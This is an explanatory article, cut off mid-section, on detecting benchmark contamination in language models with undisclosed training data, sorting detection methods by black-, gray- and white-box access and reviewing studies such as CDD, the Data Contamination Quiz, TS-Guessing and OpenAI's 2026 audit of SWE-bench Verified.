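# Detecting benchmark contamination in language models with undisclosed training data: methods by level of model access

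## What contamination is and what a tester can see of a closed model

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers. A developer runs a language model on it and publishes the share of correct answers as the model's score, which researchers and buyers use to compare models. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards institute NIST, describes these tests as a common measurement instrument, particularly useful when time, expertise or resources are short.

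Benchmark contamination is the presence of a benchmark's questions, answers or both in a model's training data. It can happen because many benchmarks are public and language models learn from enormous collections of text, much of it copied from the web. A contaminated model may score higher than its ability warrants. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares the situation to two students who both score 92%, one by reasoning through every question and the other by having had the answer key. A tester cannot tell these cases apart from the score alone, and usually cannot inspect a language model's training data either.

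This definition concerns exposure, whereas *ConStat* (2024) defines contamination by performance, comparing a model's score on the benchmark with its score on a reference benchmark. The performance definition also covers cases where developers choose among candidate models by their benchmark scores, even if no questions leaked. A model may also have seen a question once among trillions of words and retained nothing useful from it. Evidence of exposure is therefore not enough to show that a score is inflated, or vice versa.

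Some related problems fall outside the definition. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private clinical genomics test with questions based on published case reports. Even if the test never leaks, a model trained on the reports can recall answers it was meant to work out. Keeping a test private does not prevent this, though it does help against contamination. For example, the NIST evaluation program covered in PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* (July 2026) relies on datasets that model developers cannot access. A model may also find answers during a test, such as on the web, but methods for detecting contaminated training data do not address that problem.

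### How much leaked

*A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Ding and colleagues, 2024) calls exposure to a test question alone "input contamination" and exposure to the question with its official answer, or label, "input+label contamination". A question alone gives the model no answer to copy, but it can make the wording and subject familiar. *Benchmark Data Contamination of Large Language Models* (2024) ranks complete exposure, including labels, as the most severe form of contamination and describes it as relatively easy to detect.

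Measured effects don't always follow that ranking. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) sorted the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, by type of exposure and scored Meta's early LLaMA models on each group. The 13-billion-parameter model answered 46.5% of the clean questions correctly, 36.2% of those exposed without answers and 46.9% of those exposed with answers. Exposure seems to have helped little, but the groups contain different questions, and the exposed ones may have been harder.

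A controlled experiment avoids this difficulty. Ravaut and colleagues describe one in which researchers trained the small model GPT-2 from scratch three times: on its ordinary data, on that data plus the texts of four benchmarks, and on that data plus both the texts and their labels. Contamination raised performance on all the tasks, but the effect did not grow steadily with the number of copies of the benchmark data.

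Leaked benchmark questions can still contaminate a model after they are reworded. Angulo and colleagues count paraphrases and translations as direct contamination because withholding the benchmark would have prevented them. They cite an experiment in which training on rephrased test questions raised a 13-billion-parameter model to the level of GPT-4. Filters that search for matching strings of words miss such questions.

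A claim of contamination can concern one item or a whole benchmark. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) counts it as contamination if the training data gives away something about the correct label of at least one test example. Yet one leaked question in a test of 1,000 can change the score by at most a tenth of a percentage point. For a whole dataset the extent matters, and *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) reports a formal distinction between full and partial contamination. The partial kind varies widely. According to Ravaut and colleagues, a search of C4, a public collection of web text, found contamination levels from under 2% to over 50%, depending on the benchmark.

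Testing a single item or a whole benchmark also affects what a tester can detect. A test of one item has only a few dozen words to work with, while a test of a benchmark can combine weak signals from hundreds of items. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason benchmark-level detectors can work where item-level detectors do little better than chance on real training data.

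### Closed data and closed weights

A developer can publish a model's training data, its weights, both, or neither. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that make up the finished model. In public discussion, people often use the word "open" without distinguishing between published data and published weights.

- **Open weights, open data.** The research institute Ai2 (2025) released its Olmo 3 models together with Dolma 3, the 5.9-trillion-token dataset behind them. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* added five smaller "fully open" models on November 30, 2026.
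- **Open weights, closed data.** Amazon (2026) released Ergo on December 1 as an open-weights model, which customers can run on their own hardware and adapt with their own data. What they receive is the model, not the text that Amazon trained it on. This is the common pattern: The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model* notes that most so-called open-source models come with weights only, while their datasets stay private.
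- **Closed weights, closed data.** Amazon's Nova models are an example. Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report*, from December 2025, gives the company zero points for disclosing its five largest sources of licensed data, although Amazon has announced a licensing agreement with the New York Times.

The remaining combination, published data with withheld weights, poses no puzzle of this kind, because anyone could search the data for the benchmark.

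A closed-data model is one whose developer does not disclose the training data, whether or not others can download the weights. Ergo and Nova are both closed-data models. Someone who has downloaded Ergo can run more kinds of test on it than on Nova, but the weights do not list the training documents, so in both cases the tester has to infer exposure from the model's behavior. That behavior can provide evidence of exposure, but Angulo and colleagues point out that prompting a closed model cannot verify that there was no overlap. Their proposed disclosure form therefore allows "unknown" as an entry, which is often the truthful one.

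### Tokens and log-probabilities

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It writes by picking one token, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation.

*OpenAI-Compatible API with Logprobs*, a documentation page from the chip company FuriosaAI, shows token probabilities from a real exchange with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open-weight model. When asked for the capital of France, the model assigned a probability of 74% to "The" and 21% to "Paris" for the first token of its reply. The reply began with "The", and after "The capital of France is", the model assigned 99.2% to "Paris" and 0.2% to "Lyon".

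Software usually reports the natural logarithm of the probability instead, the log-probability. Certainty is 0, and the number falls as the token becomes less likely: −2.0 corresponds to 13.5% and −5.0 to 0.7%. Logarithms are convenient because the probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and for long texts that product becomes vanishingly small. Log-probabilities can be added instead. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens T gives the average log-likelihood, on which many detectors build:

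$$LL(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1})$$

For the six tokens of "The capital of France is Paris", the log-probabilities add up to −0.33, so the model gave the whole sentence a probability of about 72%. The average per token is −0.055. *Fast-MIA* (2025) also defines perplexity, a common measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, as the exponential of the negative of this average. Here it is 1.06, close to the minimum of 1.

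### Three levels of access

Researchers sort detection methods by what the tester can obtain from the model. With black-box access, the tester can only send prompts and read the text the model returns. Gray-box access adds the probabilities the model gives to tokens. With white-box access, the tester has the weights and can read activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes on the way to its output), compute gradients (how a small change in each weight would alter the result) and fine-tune the model (train it further). Some papers add access to the training data itself as a fourth level.

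Suppose a benchmark contains this question: "Mirela packs 7 crates with 18 lemons each and gives away 9 lemons. How many lemons are left?" The official answer is 117. The question and the log-probabilities in the table are invented.

| Access | What the tester sends | What the tester gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The question | "117 lemons are left." |
| Gray-box, generated text only | The question | The same reply, with a log-probability for each of its tokens, such as −0.05 for "117" |
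| Gray-box, supplied text | The question followed by the official answer | A log-probability for each token sent, except the very first, such as −0.1 for the first "lemons" |
| White-box | The question and answer, run on the tester's own copy | All of the above, plus activations and gradients, and a model that the tester can fine-tune |

Gray-box access takes two forms, which differ greatly in how much they help detect contamination. In the first, the tester sees probabilities only for text that the model generates. The only new information is then the model's 95% confidence in "117", and a model that can multiply would be just as confident. In the second, the tester can get probabilities for supplied text, including the wording of the question and the details that its writer chose freely. Skill in arithmetic does not help a model predict that Mirela's crates hold lemons rather than pears,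 so a probability of 90% for "lemons" at that point suggests that the sentence was in the training data. This evidence is not conclusive, because a question about crates of fruit has a limited number of likely continuations.

vLLM, a widely used program for running open-weight models, has separate settings for returning the log-probabilities of output tokens and of prompt tokens. A commercial interface may offer less. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* documents a setting for output tokens only. Ravaut and colleagues define gray-box access as access to "output token probability distributions", which leaves unclear whether a tester can get probabilities for the tokens of a text they choose.

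Black-box access can also yield rough probabilities, but only through repeated sampling. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) estimates the probability of a given next token by sampling up to 16 continuations of the same opening and counting how often that token appears. If "lemons" appears in 12 of 16, the estimate is 75%. Sixteen samples are too few to distinguish a probability of 1% from one in a million, because in both cases the count will usually be zero.

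### Reading a detector's result

Many of the methods are forms of membership inference, which means deciding from a model's behavior whether a given text was in its training data. Texts that were in the data are called members, and all others are non-members. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to give each text a score and compare it with a threshold. For example, if the score is the average log-likelihood and the threshold is −1.8, a detector would classify a question that scores −1.3 as a member and one that scores −2.4 as a non-member.

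Researchers test a detector on texts whose status they know. The AUC is the chance that a random member scores above a random non-member. Suppose three members score −1.0, −1.3 and −2.1, and three non-members score −1.6, −1.9 and −2.4. The member scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairings of a member with a non-member, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.

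The AUC does not depend on a threshold, but deciding whether to flag a case requires one. At a threshold of −1.8, the detector flags two of the three members and one non-member, which scored −1.6. Its false-positive rate, the share of uncontaminated cases it wrongly flags, is one in three. Even a much lower rate can mislead, because a detector with a false-positive rate of 5% will flag about 50 questions in a clean benchmark of 1,000.

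Two detectors with nearly the same AUC can differ considerably in how many contaminated datasets they find when the tester allows few false positives. Lau and colleagues compared their text-only method with one that needs log-probabilities, on models whose training data is known. The AUCs were 0.95 and 0.96, but at a 5% false positive rate, the text-only method found 89% of the exposed datasets and the log-probability method found 70%.

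A p-value is the probability that a model never exposed to the benchmark would produce a result at least as strong as the observed one by chance. For example, a tester might show a model ten benchmark questions, each next to a reworded version, and ask it to pick the originals. An unexposed model should be right about half the time, so its chance of getting nine or ten right is 11 in 1,024. A score of nine therefore has a p-value of about 0.011. Real tests can give far lower p-values. The sampling procedure with up to 16 continuations gave p-values below 0.0002 for the open-data model OLMo-7B.

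A tester who flags a model only when the p-value is below 0.05 will wrongly flag at most 5% of clean models. A p-value of 0.011 would therefore lead to a flag, but it does not mean that the model has a 1.1% probability of being clean. The 5% limit also depends on the assumption about chance. If the original questions read more naturally than the reworded ones, a model that never saw the benchmark will also prefer the originals, and the p-value will be small even though the model is clean.

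## A 2025 survey that sorts the methods by access, checked entry by entry

The 2025 version of a survey by Ravaut and colleagues covers more than 50 detection techniques. For models with undisclosed training data, it sorts methods by the minimum level of access they require, so an auditor can see which tests will run on a given model. It also divides these methods into four families. Performance analysis compares a model's scores on different datasets, such as those released before and after its training cutoff. Membership inference, as the survey uses the term, tests whether a whole text was in the training data. Memorization methods look for recall of shorter passages, mostly by prompting the model to complete or recognize them. Model confidence methods look for tokens that the model predicts with suspicious certainty.

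The table below condenses theirs and adds the number of entries in each cell.

| Family | Black-box | Gray-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance analysis | 5 (score comparisons across datasets or dates) | 0 | 0 |
| Membership inference | 4 (MIA-Tuner, MaxNorm, SPV-MIA, S2-MIA) | 4 (ReCaLL, PREMIA, CAMIA, EM-MIA) | 0 |
| Memorization | 8 (including the Data Contamination Quiz, the Local Order Quiz and TS-Guessing) | 0 | 1 (an experiment that trains models on leaked data) |
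| Model confidence | 1 (a test of question order) | 7 (including Min-K% Prob, Min-K%++, DC-PDD, SURP and CDD) | 2 (including DICE) |
| Total | 18 | 11 | 3 |

Ravaut and colleagues define black-box access as seeing only the output text. More than half of the 32 entries are in the black-box column, but several do not fit that definition, so outsiders probably have fewer tests to choose from than it appears. Five entries are listed at the wrong access level, and a sixth does not test training data.

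### Methods that need more than text

The only confidence method in the survey's black-box column comes from *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023). It tests whether a model gives a benchmark's questions a higher probability in their published order than in shuffled orders. The method is gray-box, because it needs an interface that returns the log-probability of text the tester submits. Ravaut and colleagues describe the comparison of log-probabilities correctly in their text, and note that confidence methods need gray-box or white-box access. The 2023 paper's title may have caused the error, since it uses "black box" to mean that the tester has neither the weights nor the training data.

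Two of the membership-inference entries also need probabilities, going by the survey's own descriptions, which makes them gray-box. MaxNorm tests whether a model trained on an entire document, such as a book or a scientific paper. It turns the probabilities of the document's tokens into features for a separate classifier, which reached an AUC of up to 0.86. SPV-MIA starts with a step that needs only text, in which the target model generates material for a reference model. It then compares how the two models' probabilities change between a text and its paraphrases, which a tester who sees only text cannot do.

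*MIA-Tuner* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) requires even more of the tester, who must be able to see token-level scores, be able to fine-tune the model or use a fine-tuning service, and have a small set of known members and non-members. The method trains a soft prompt, a short sequence of adjustable numbers placed in front of the text, where ordinary prompt words would go. For a chat model, the training teaches it to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a text was in its pretraining data. For a model without chat training, it widens the gap between the probabilities of members and non-members.

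After training, a tester could read the chat version's answer from its text output, because the answer depends only on whether "Yes" or "No" is more likely. But training a soft prompt takes more access than sending prompts and reading replies, so MIA-Tuner is a white-box method unless a commercial fine-tuning service supports the same training, which the paper suggests is possible for ChatGPT. Its reported AUC of about 0.9 may overstate how well it detects training data, because the members and non-members were Wikipedia articles from before and after a cutoff date. Ravaut and colleagues describe a simple word-count classifier that could separate such groups without using a language model.

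S2-MIA does run on text alone, but it tests whether a document is in a retrieval system's database, not whether the model was trained on it. Such a system looks up documents in the database and gives them to the model along with the user's question. S2-MIA compares the document with the system's output, and it works fairly well, with an AUC above 0.85 on two question-answering datasets.

### CDD: how much repeated answers vary

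Ravaut and colleagues' table lists CDD (contamination detection via output distribution) as gray-box, but their text describes it as black-box, and it needs only sampled text. *Generalization or Memorization* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method, which is based on the idea that a model that has memorized an answer will keep giving nearly the same answer, even when the sampling is random enough to produce variety.

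The randomness depends on a setting called temperature. At temperature 0 the model always picks the likeliest token, and higher values give other tokens more of a chance. CDD works as follows:

1. The tester sends the question, without its answer, once at temperature 0 and keeps the reply as a reference.
2. The tester sends the same question 50 more times at temperature 0.8.
3. For each of the 50 replies, a program counts the edit distance to the reference, meaning the smallest number of tokens to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other.
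4. The program calculates the share of replies that are close to the reference. This share is the peakedness.

In symbols, for a model M and a question x:

$$\text{Peak}(M;x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{I}\left(ED(s_i, s_0) \le \alpha\, l\right)$$

Here s₀ is the reference, s₁ to sₙ are the n = 50 samples, ED is the edit distance, and l is the length of the longest reply, capped at 100 tokens. The indicator 𝕀 is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With the default α of 0.05, a reply of 100 tokens counts as close if it is within five edits of the reference. If 12 of the 50 replies are that close, the peakedness is 0.24. CDD flags a question when the peakedness exceeds 0.01, so one close reply is enough, since it gives 0.02.

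Dong and colleagues support the idea with a calculation. If a model gives each token a probability of 95% on average, it will produce a particular run of 100 tokens only about 0.6% of the time, so repeated answers should be rare without memorization. But by the same arithmetic, at least one of 50 samples would match the reference exactly about 26% of the time, and one match triggers a flag. If the average probability is 99%, a match is almost certain. A model can therefore look contaminated just because it gives its tokens high probabilities.

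Short answers make this worse. In the earlier example about Mirela's lemons, the reply "117 lemons are left." is only a few tokens long, so 5% of its length is less than one edit and only exact copies count as close. But any model that can do the arithmetic may well produce several exact copies. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, 2024) raises the same objection for multiple-choice questions. CDD is better suited to long answers that a model could word in many ways, such as programs and worked solutions.

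To test CDD, Dong and colleagues fine-tuned four models of about 7 billion parameters on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, or GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They used the original items for some models and reworded versions for others. Across 2,224 cases, half of them contaminated, CDD classified 72% of the code cases and 71% of the math cases correctly, with AUCs of 0.76 and 0.85. Perplexity had AUCs of 0.49 and 0.70, even though it uses probabilities that CDD doesn't need.

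They then applied CDD to ChatGPT with stricter settings that counted only exact copies and required more than 20% of the samples to match. CDD flagged 24% of the HumanEval problems for the June 2023 version and 41% for the November 2023 version. It flagged none of 90 easy programming problems published after the training cutoff. This negative control is limited because ChatGPT solved 61% to 72% of the HumanEval problems but only 6% to 8% of the new ones. A model seldom writes the same program twice for a problem it usually fails to solve, whether or not the problem was in its training data.

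A rewritten version of HumanEval is a closer match in difficulty. ChatGPT solved 43% to 47% of its problems, and CDD flagged 10% to 11% of them. That supports the case for contamination. However, the rewriting included translation into German, French and Chinese, which may itself have made ChatGPT's replies more varied.

The companion method, TED, is meant to correct the score. It discards duplicate replies and replies close to the reference, then grades the rest. This lowered the November version's HumanEval score from 72% to 60%.

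CDD did much worse in a later test. Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, fine-tuned models of 70 million to 410 million parameters on data that included known copies of test items from GSM8K, HumanEval and MATH, a set of competition problems. On the largest model, Sela compared the methods in 27 conditions that varied the dataset, the number of copies and the type of fine-tuning. CDD's accuracy exceeded 55% in only seven of them, compared with 26 for perplexity and 25 for Min-K% Prob, which scores a text by its least likely tokens. When the training data held just one copy of each item, CDD's accuracy was 50% to 53%, no better than guessing.

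CDD worked only when training had made the model's answers nearly identical to each other. With ten copies of each GSM8K item and the lightest fine-tuning, which trained parameters equal to less than 0.2% of the model's total, CDD stayed at 51% while perplexity reached 78%. With full fine-tuning on the same data, CDD reached 96%. The lightly tuned model had learned from the leaked items, since its probabilities had shifted, but it still worded its answers differently each time.

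The two studies reach different conclusions about whether CDD outperforms probability-based methods, possibly because their designs differ. Sela measured the probabilities of the questions, within one model at a time, and gave every method its best possible threshold. Dong and colleagues measured the probabilities of the answers and pooled cases from many differently trained models, for which a single perplexity threshold works poorly. Sela's models are also tiny by current standards, and larger models memorize more readily, so CDD may detect more contamination in a commercial model than it did in Sela's experiments. Because CDD detects memorized answers rather than exposure, low peakedness is weak evidence that a model is clean.

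### A rule for placing methods

The corrections all place a method at the lowest level of access at which it still runs. That level depends on what the tester must send and receive to reach a verdict, not on the wording of the paper's title or the family the method belongs to. CDD measures something about a model's probabilities, but it can do so by counting similar replies, so it is black-box. It assumes that the interface has a temperature setting.

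"Still runs" has to mean that the method is practical to run. Otherwise every gray-box method would count as black-box, because repeated sampling can estimate any probability given enough samples. The question-order test needs the probabilities of long texts with many unlikely tokens. Estimating these would take far too many samples, so the test remains gray-box unless someone finds a more practical substitute.

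Min-K% Prob, Min-K%++, DC-PDD and SURP also stay at the gray-box level, but they use the probabilities of the benchmark's own words, so they need gray-box access that can score text the user supplies.

After the corrections, the table has 14 black-box, 13 gray-box and 4 white-box entries, with S2-MIA left out. The black-box membership-inference cell no longer contains any method for testing training data. Text alone may still reveal membership. In the Data Contamination Quiz, a model has to pick a benchmark item's original wording from among paraphrases. This serves much the same purpose as membership inference, but Ravaut and colleagues count it as a memorization method. Lau and colleagues proposed their text-only method in 2026, too late to be included in the survey.

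At least two of the 14 entries are not tests that an outsider could run to detect benchmark contamination. "According to" prompting is meant to make models quote their sources more faithfully, and Google's study measured how often its own Gemma models recited documents that Google knew were in the training data. The table omits guided prompting, a text-only method that the survey describes in detail, in which the tester names the dataset and asks the model to complete one of its items. It also credits the Data Contamination Quiz to the wrong paper.

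### Where training-data access belongs

This table omits searches of the training data, which Ravaut and colleagues cover separately as methods for models with open data. Other researchers do classify these searches by access level but disagree about which level they belong to.

In *Evading Data Contamination Detection for Language Models is (too) Easy*, Dekoninck, Müller and colleagues (2024) add a fourth level, oracle access, for methods that need the training data. Of the 23 methods in their overview, six are black-box, ten are gray-box and seven are oracle. They list no white-box methods because they knew of none at the time. Ravaut and colleagues later listed DICE, a white-box method that examines a model's internal activations. Dekoninck and colleagues also classify the question-order test as gray-box, which agrees with the correction above. They showed that deliberately rewording test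 items weakens detectors at every level of access they tested.

Two other surveys put training-data access under white-box access. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* defines white-box detection as relying on full access to the model's architecture or its training data, so it groups DICE with searches for word sequences shared by the benchmark and the training data. It also lists CDD as black-box, contrary to the table by Ravaut and colleagues. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, use "white-box" for a method that has a language model search training data for reworded benchmark items.

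This usage is misleading for a model such as Amazon's Ergo, because downloading it gives a tester white-box access in the ordinary sense but not the training data. Someone with a copy of the training data can also search it for a benchmark without running the model. Since neither kind of access includes the other, training-data access is better treated as a separate category than as part of the white-box level or a step above it. Dekoninck and colleagues say that only developers can use oracle methods, which is true of most models but not of fully open ones such as Olmo 3.

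The level of access also limits what a result can show. For gray-box methods, Ulurmak and Kurban warn that the meaning of a score can change with the model family, the tokenizer and the texts used for comparison. Black-box score comparisons must separate exposure from ordinary differences in difficulty and from sensitivity to prompt wording. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend reporting "no contamination detected" as a result that holds only for the method and access used.

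### Sorting by assumption instead

A tester's access to a model determines which detection methods they can run, but whether the results are correct depends on assumptions about how models behave when given text from their training data. Fu, Uzuner and colleagues reviewed 50 papers and sorted the methods by those assumptions.

Nine of the papers compare benchmark items directly with the training data. These methods need no assumption about the model's behavior, but the developer must have disclosed the data and made it available. In October 2024 the reviewers checked the top ten models on a public leaderboard and found that developers had not disclosed the training data for any of them. Of the other papers, 16 analyze probabilities, 20 have the model generate or select text, and five test whether it has memorized answers. The table lists the eight assumptions behind most of these methods.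 Its access column applies the placement rule and is not part of the original review.

| What the method assumes about text the model has seen | Lowest access | Does it fail under some conditions? |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives it a higher probability than unseen text | Gray-box | Yes |
| The model gives it a much higher probability than a similar, unseen version | Gray-box | Yes |
| The model gives it a much higher probability than another model that has not seen it | Gray-box | Yes |
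| Given the opening, the model reproduces the rest word for word | Black-box | Yes |
| The model can fill in key details, such as a missing name or date | Black-box | Not established |
| The model's continuations vary little across samples | Black-box | Yes |
| Given the dataset's name and format, the model produces items from it | Black-box | Yes |
| The model scores much higher on the dataset than on a modified copy | Black-box | Not established |

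Earlier studies had already found that four of these assumptions can fail. Fu, Uzuner and colleagues tested three themselves: higher probability, word-for-word reproduction and low variation. They used two models with known pretraining data, Pythia and OLMo-2, and two with known fine-tuning data, Zephyr and BioMistral-NLU. For each dataset, they compared up to 1,000 items used in training with up to 1,000 held-out items. Both groups came from the same source, so differences in subject or date could not easily reveal which items had been used in training.

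On pretraining data, the methods did little better than guessing. The AUC, averaged over all the measures, ranged from 0.49 to 0.53 depending on the dataset. On fine-tuning data, the averages ranged from 0.52 to 0.74, with large differences between methods. For one medical dataset, perplexity over the first 200 tokens separated seen from unseen items almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. A measure of the variety in the model's next-token predictions reached 0.93. The measure of word-for-word memorization stayed below 0.5 on the same dataset.

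The researchers suspect that models learn the general patterns of their pretraining data instead of memorizing individual items, because the datasets are so large. This is discouraging for tests of a single benchmark question that appeared once or twice in pretraining, but less so for tests of whole benchmarks. The experiment measured variation using next-token probabilities instead of complete sampled answers, so it did not test CDD directly.

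Another experiment used a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters to compare seen items from one subject area with unseen items from another. The AUC was high when the seen items came from an area with text that was easy for the model to predict, and low when the unseen items did. Perplexity mostly measured how predictable each kind of text was. A tester who compares a benchmark with unseen text from a different field can therefore get a high AUC even if the model has memorized none of the benchmark.

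## Asking a model to reproduce the test: OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified

The most direct black-box test is to ask the model to reproduce the benchmark. If it produces wording that wasn't in the prompt and that it couldn't have worked out for itself, the wording must have come from its training data. The main difficulty is ruling out that the model worked out the wording, which gets harder as models improve. Researchers published three versions of the test in 2023. In 2026, OpenAI ran a far more elaborate version on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark.

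### Three methods from 2023

In guided prompting, the tester names a dataset and one of its splits (the training, validation or test portion), gives the opening of an item and its label, if it has one, and asks the model to finish the item exactly as it appears in the dataset. Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, tried this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with ten random items from each split, and compared two rules for flagging a split as contaminated. Under the overlap rule, the tester also sends a prompt without the dataset's name, and flags the split if naming the dataset brings the completions significantly closer to the originals. Under the matching rule, the tester flags the split if at least one of the ten completions matches the original exactly, or at least two match it nearly. GPT-4 judges what counts as a match, using a few human judgments as examples.

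The matching rule indicated that GPT-4 had seen test or validation items from three of seven datasets: AG News (sorting news articles by topic), WNLI (working out what a pronoun refers to) and XSum (one-sentence news summaries). Its results matched human experts' judgments on all 14 splits for GPT-4 and on 13 of 14 for GPT-3.5. But the experts applied the same rule to the same completions, so their agreement shows only that GPT-4 can recognize a match. Golchin and Surdeanu got better evidence by planting contamination. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on parts of three datasets it had previously failed to reproduce, and it then produced at least one exact match from each.

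One of Golchin and Surdeanu's examples shows how a model could pass without having seen the item. The prompt gave GPT-4 a WNLI text about a dog that chases a cat up a tree, ending "It waited at the top", and a label meaning that the second sentence follows from the first. GPT-4 wrote "The cat waited at the top", which matched the original exactly. WNLI's second sentences typically repeat part of the text with a noun in place of the pronoun, so anyone who knows the format could write the same sentence. When the prompt omitted the dataset's name, GPT-4 wrote a longer sentence that did not match. Golchin and Surdeanu argue that only contamination can explain an improvement from naming the dataset, but the model can also infer the format from the name. A news summary with several specific details would be much harder to guess.

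Under guided prompting, GPT-4's June 2023 version completed partial items, but the November 2023 version often refused. *Data Contamination Quiz* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2023) avoids these refusals by asking for a single letter. Each question offers the original item, three copies in which GPT-4 has replaced some words with synonyms, and "none of the provided options". The prompt names the dataset and asks which option has the exact original wording.

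Models tend to favor certain letters, so the tester first gives a quiz with four reworded copies and no originals. On 100 items from the AG News training split, GPT-4 chose A 29 times, "none" 71 times, and B, C and D never. The tester then places the originals under each letter that the model chose less than a fifth of the time, one letter per run, and keeps the highest score. GPT-4 picked the original 88 times under B, 80 under C and 75 under D, so the upper estimate is 88%. The lower estimate corrects for chance:

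$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of originals the model picked in the best run, and p_e is how often it chose the same letter when no original was among the options. For GPT-4 on AG News, p_e is 0 and both estimates are 88%. If a model picks 55% of the originals and p_e is 16%, the lower estimate is 46%. The quiz gives a range for the share of items that leaked, with no threshold for flagging a dataset.

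The upper estimates of GPT-4's contamination ranged from 51% to 95% for the test or validation splits of the seven datasets, whereas guided prompting had recovered at most 15% of the items in any of them. Golchin and Surdeanu also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 1,000 items from each of two datasets that were too new to be in the models' original training data. The upper estimates were 70% to 87% on quizzes made entirely of leaked items and 2% to 5% on quizzes with none.

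That is a good negative control for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, but GPT-4 did not get one. GPT-4 might identify an original by style alone, since a journalist is more likely to write "investing £35m in opening three new hotels" than "allocating £35m for the opening of". GPT-4 also wrote the reworded copies, so it may recognize its own style. In a separate check, Golchin and Surdeanu put a fresh reworded copy where the original would have been, and GPT-4 did not favor it. This rules out a bias toward that option's letter, but does not show whether GPT-4 would pick an original it had never seen. On HumanEval, the quiz gave an upper estimate of 57% contamination, while OpenAI's search of the training data had found about 25%. The search may have missed some copies, or GPT-4 may have spotted originals by their style.

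TS-Guessing, short for testset slot guessing, hides one of the wrong answers to a multiple-choice question. The model sees the question and the other answers, including which one is correct, and must reproduce the hidden answer exactly. In *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (2023), Deng, Zhao and colleagues first removed questions whose options were simple, such as "yes" and "no", or closely resembled each other. They treated a high rate of exact matches as grounds for suspicion but set no threshold. ChatGPT reproduced 52% of the hidden options in MMLU and GPT-4 reproduced 57%, but neither exceeded 12% on any of the other five benchmarks. Fine-tuning ChatGPT on MMLU's test questions raised its rate to nearly 100%.

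Expertise in a subject does not reveal which wrong answers a question writer chose, so this test is harder to pass by skill alone. Some wrong answers are still easy to guess. One MMLU question asks which option is *not* a nonstate actor that threatens the United States. The correct answer is China, and ChatGPT filled in the hidden option, "Drug traffickers", which is an obvious choice for such a list. Deng and colleagues point out that GPT-4 did little better than the weaker ChatGPT, which suggests that general ability was not the main cause.

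Testing models on new questions is a more direct check. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) applied TS-Guessing to Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three restored far fewer options in newly generated questions on machine learning and finance than in older benchmarks. This is consistent with contamination, but the wrong answers in the new questions may instead be harder to predict.

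### How OpenAI questioned the models

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix real software. Each task comes from a resolved issue (a reported problem) in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the issue text and the code from before the fix, and must write a change that passes tests it cannot see. The project developers' fix is the reference solution. In August 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks, after software engineers had screened out tasks they considered unfair. The issues, fixes and surrounding discussion are all public, and many AI developers train models on the same projects.

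OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) recommended abandoning the benchmark because of contamination and faulty tests. OpenAI had reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. For example, some tests require a particular function name that does not appear in the issue.

These flaws also exposed contamination, because a model that passes such a test may know something that wasn't in the task. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that this parameter might have been added around Django 4.1 or 4.2. OpenAI could read that reasoning because GPT-5.2 is its own model, while an outsider could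 have seen only that the model passed. But the reasoning suggests knowledge of Django's release history, which a model could have learned from the project's documentation without seeing the benchmark task.

To look for contamination more broadly, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task: its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The procedure had five steps:

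1. GPT-5 received the task's ID, its description, the reference fix and the tests.
2. It questioned the target model for up to 15 turns, changing its approach in response to the replies. It could vary the system prompt, the user prompt and the prefill, which is an opening that the tester writes for the model's reply and which not every interface allows.
3. After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new task-specific information the reply contained and rated the contamination on a scale from "none" to "strong".
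4. For each strong case, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away.
5. OpenAI's researchers read the strong cases that they planned to publish.

The 2023 methods used fixed prompts, so a refusal or an unhelpful reply ended the attempt. GPT-5 could try again with a different prompt, and because it had the answer, it could detect when a reply was close. Having the answer also meant that GPT-5 might give hints that made the answer easy to guess, so the procedure needed the second judge.

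### Three published transcripts

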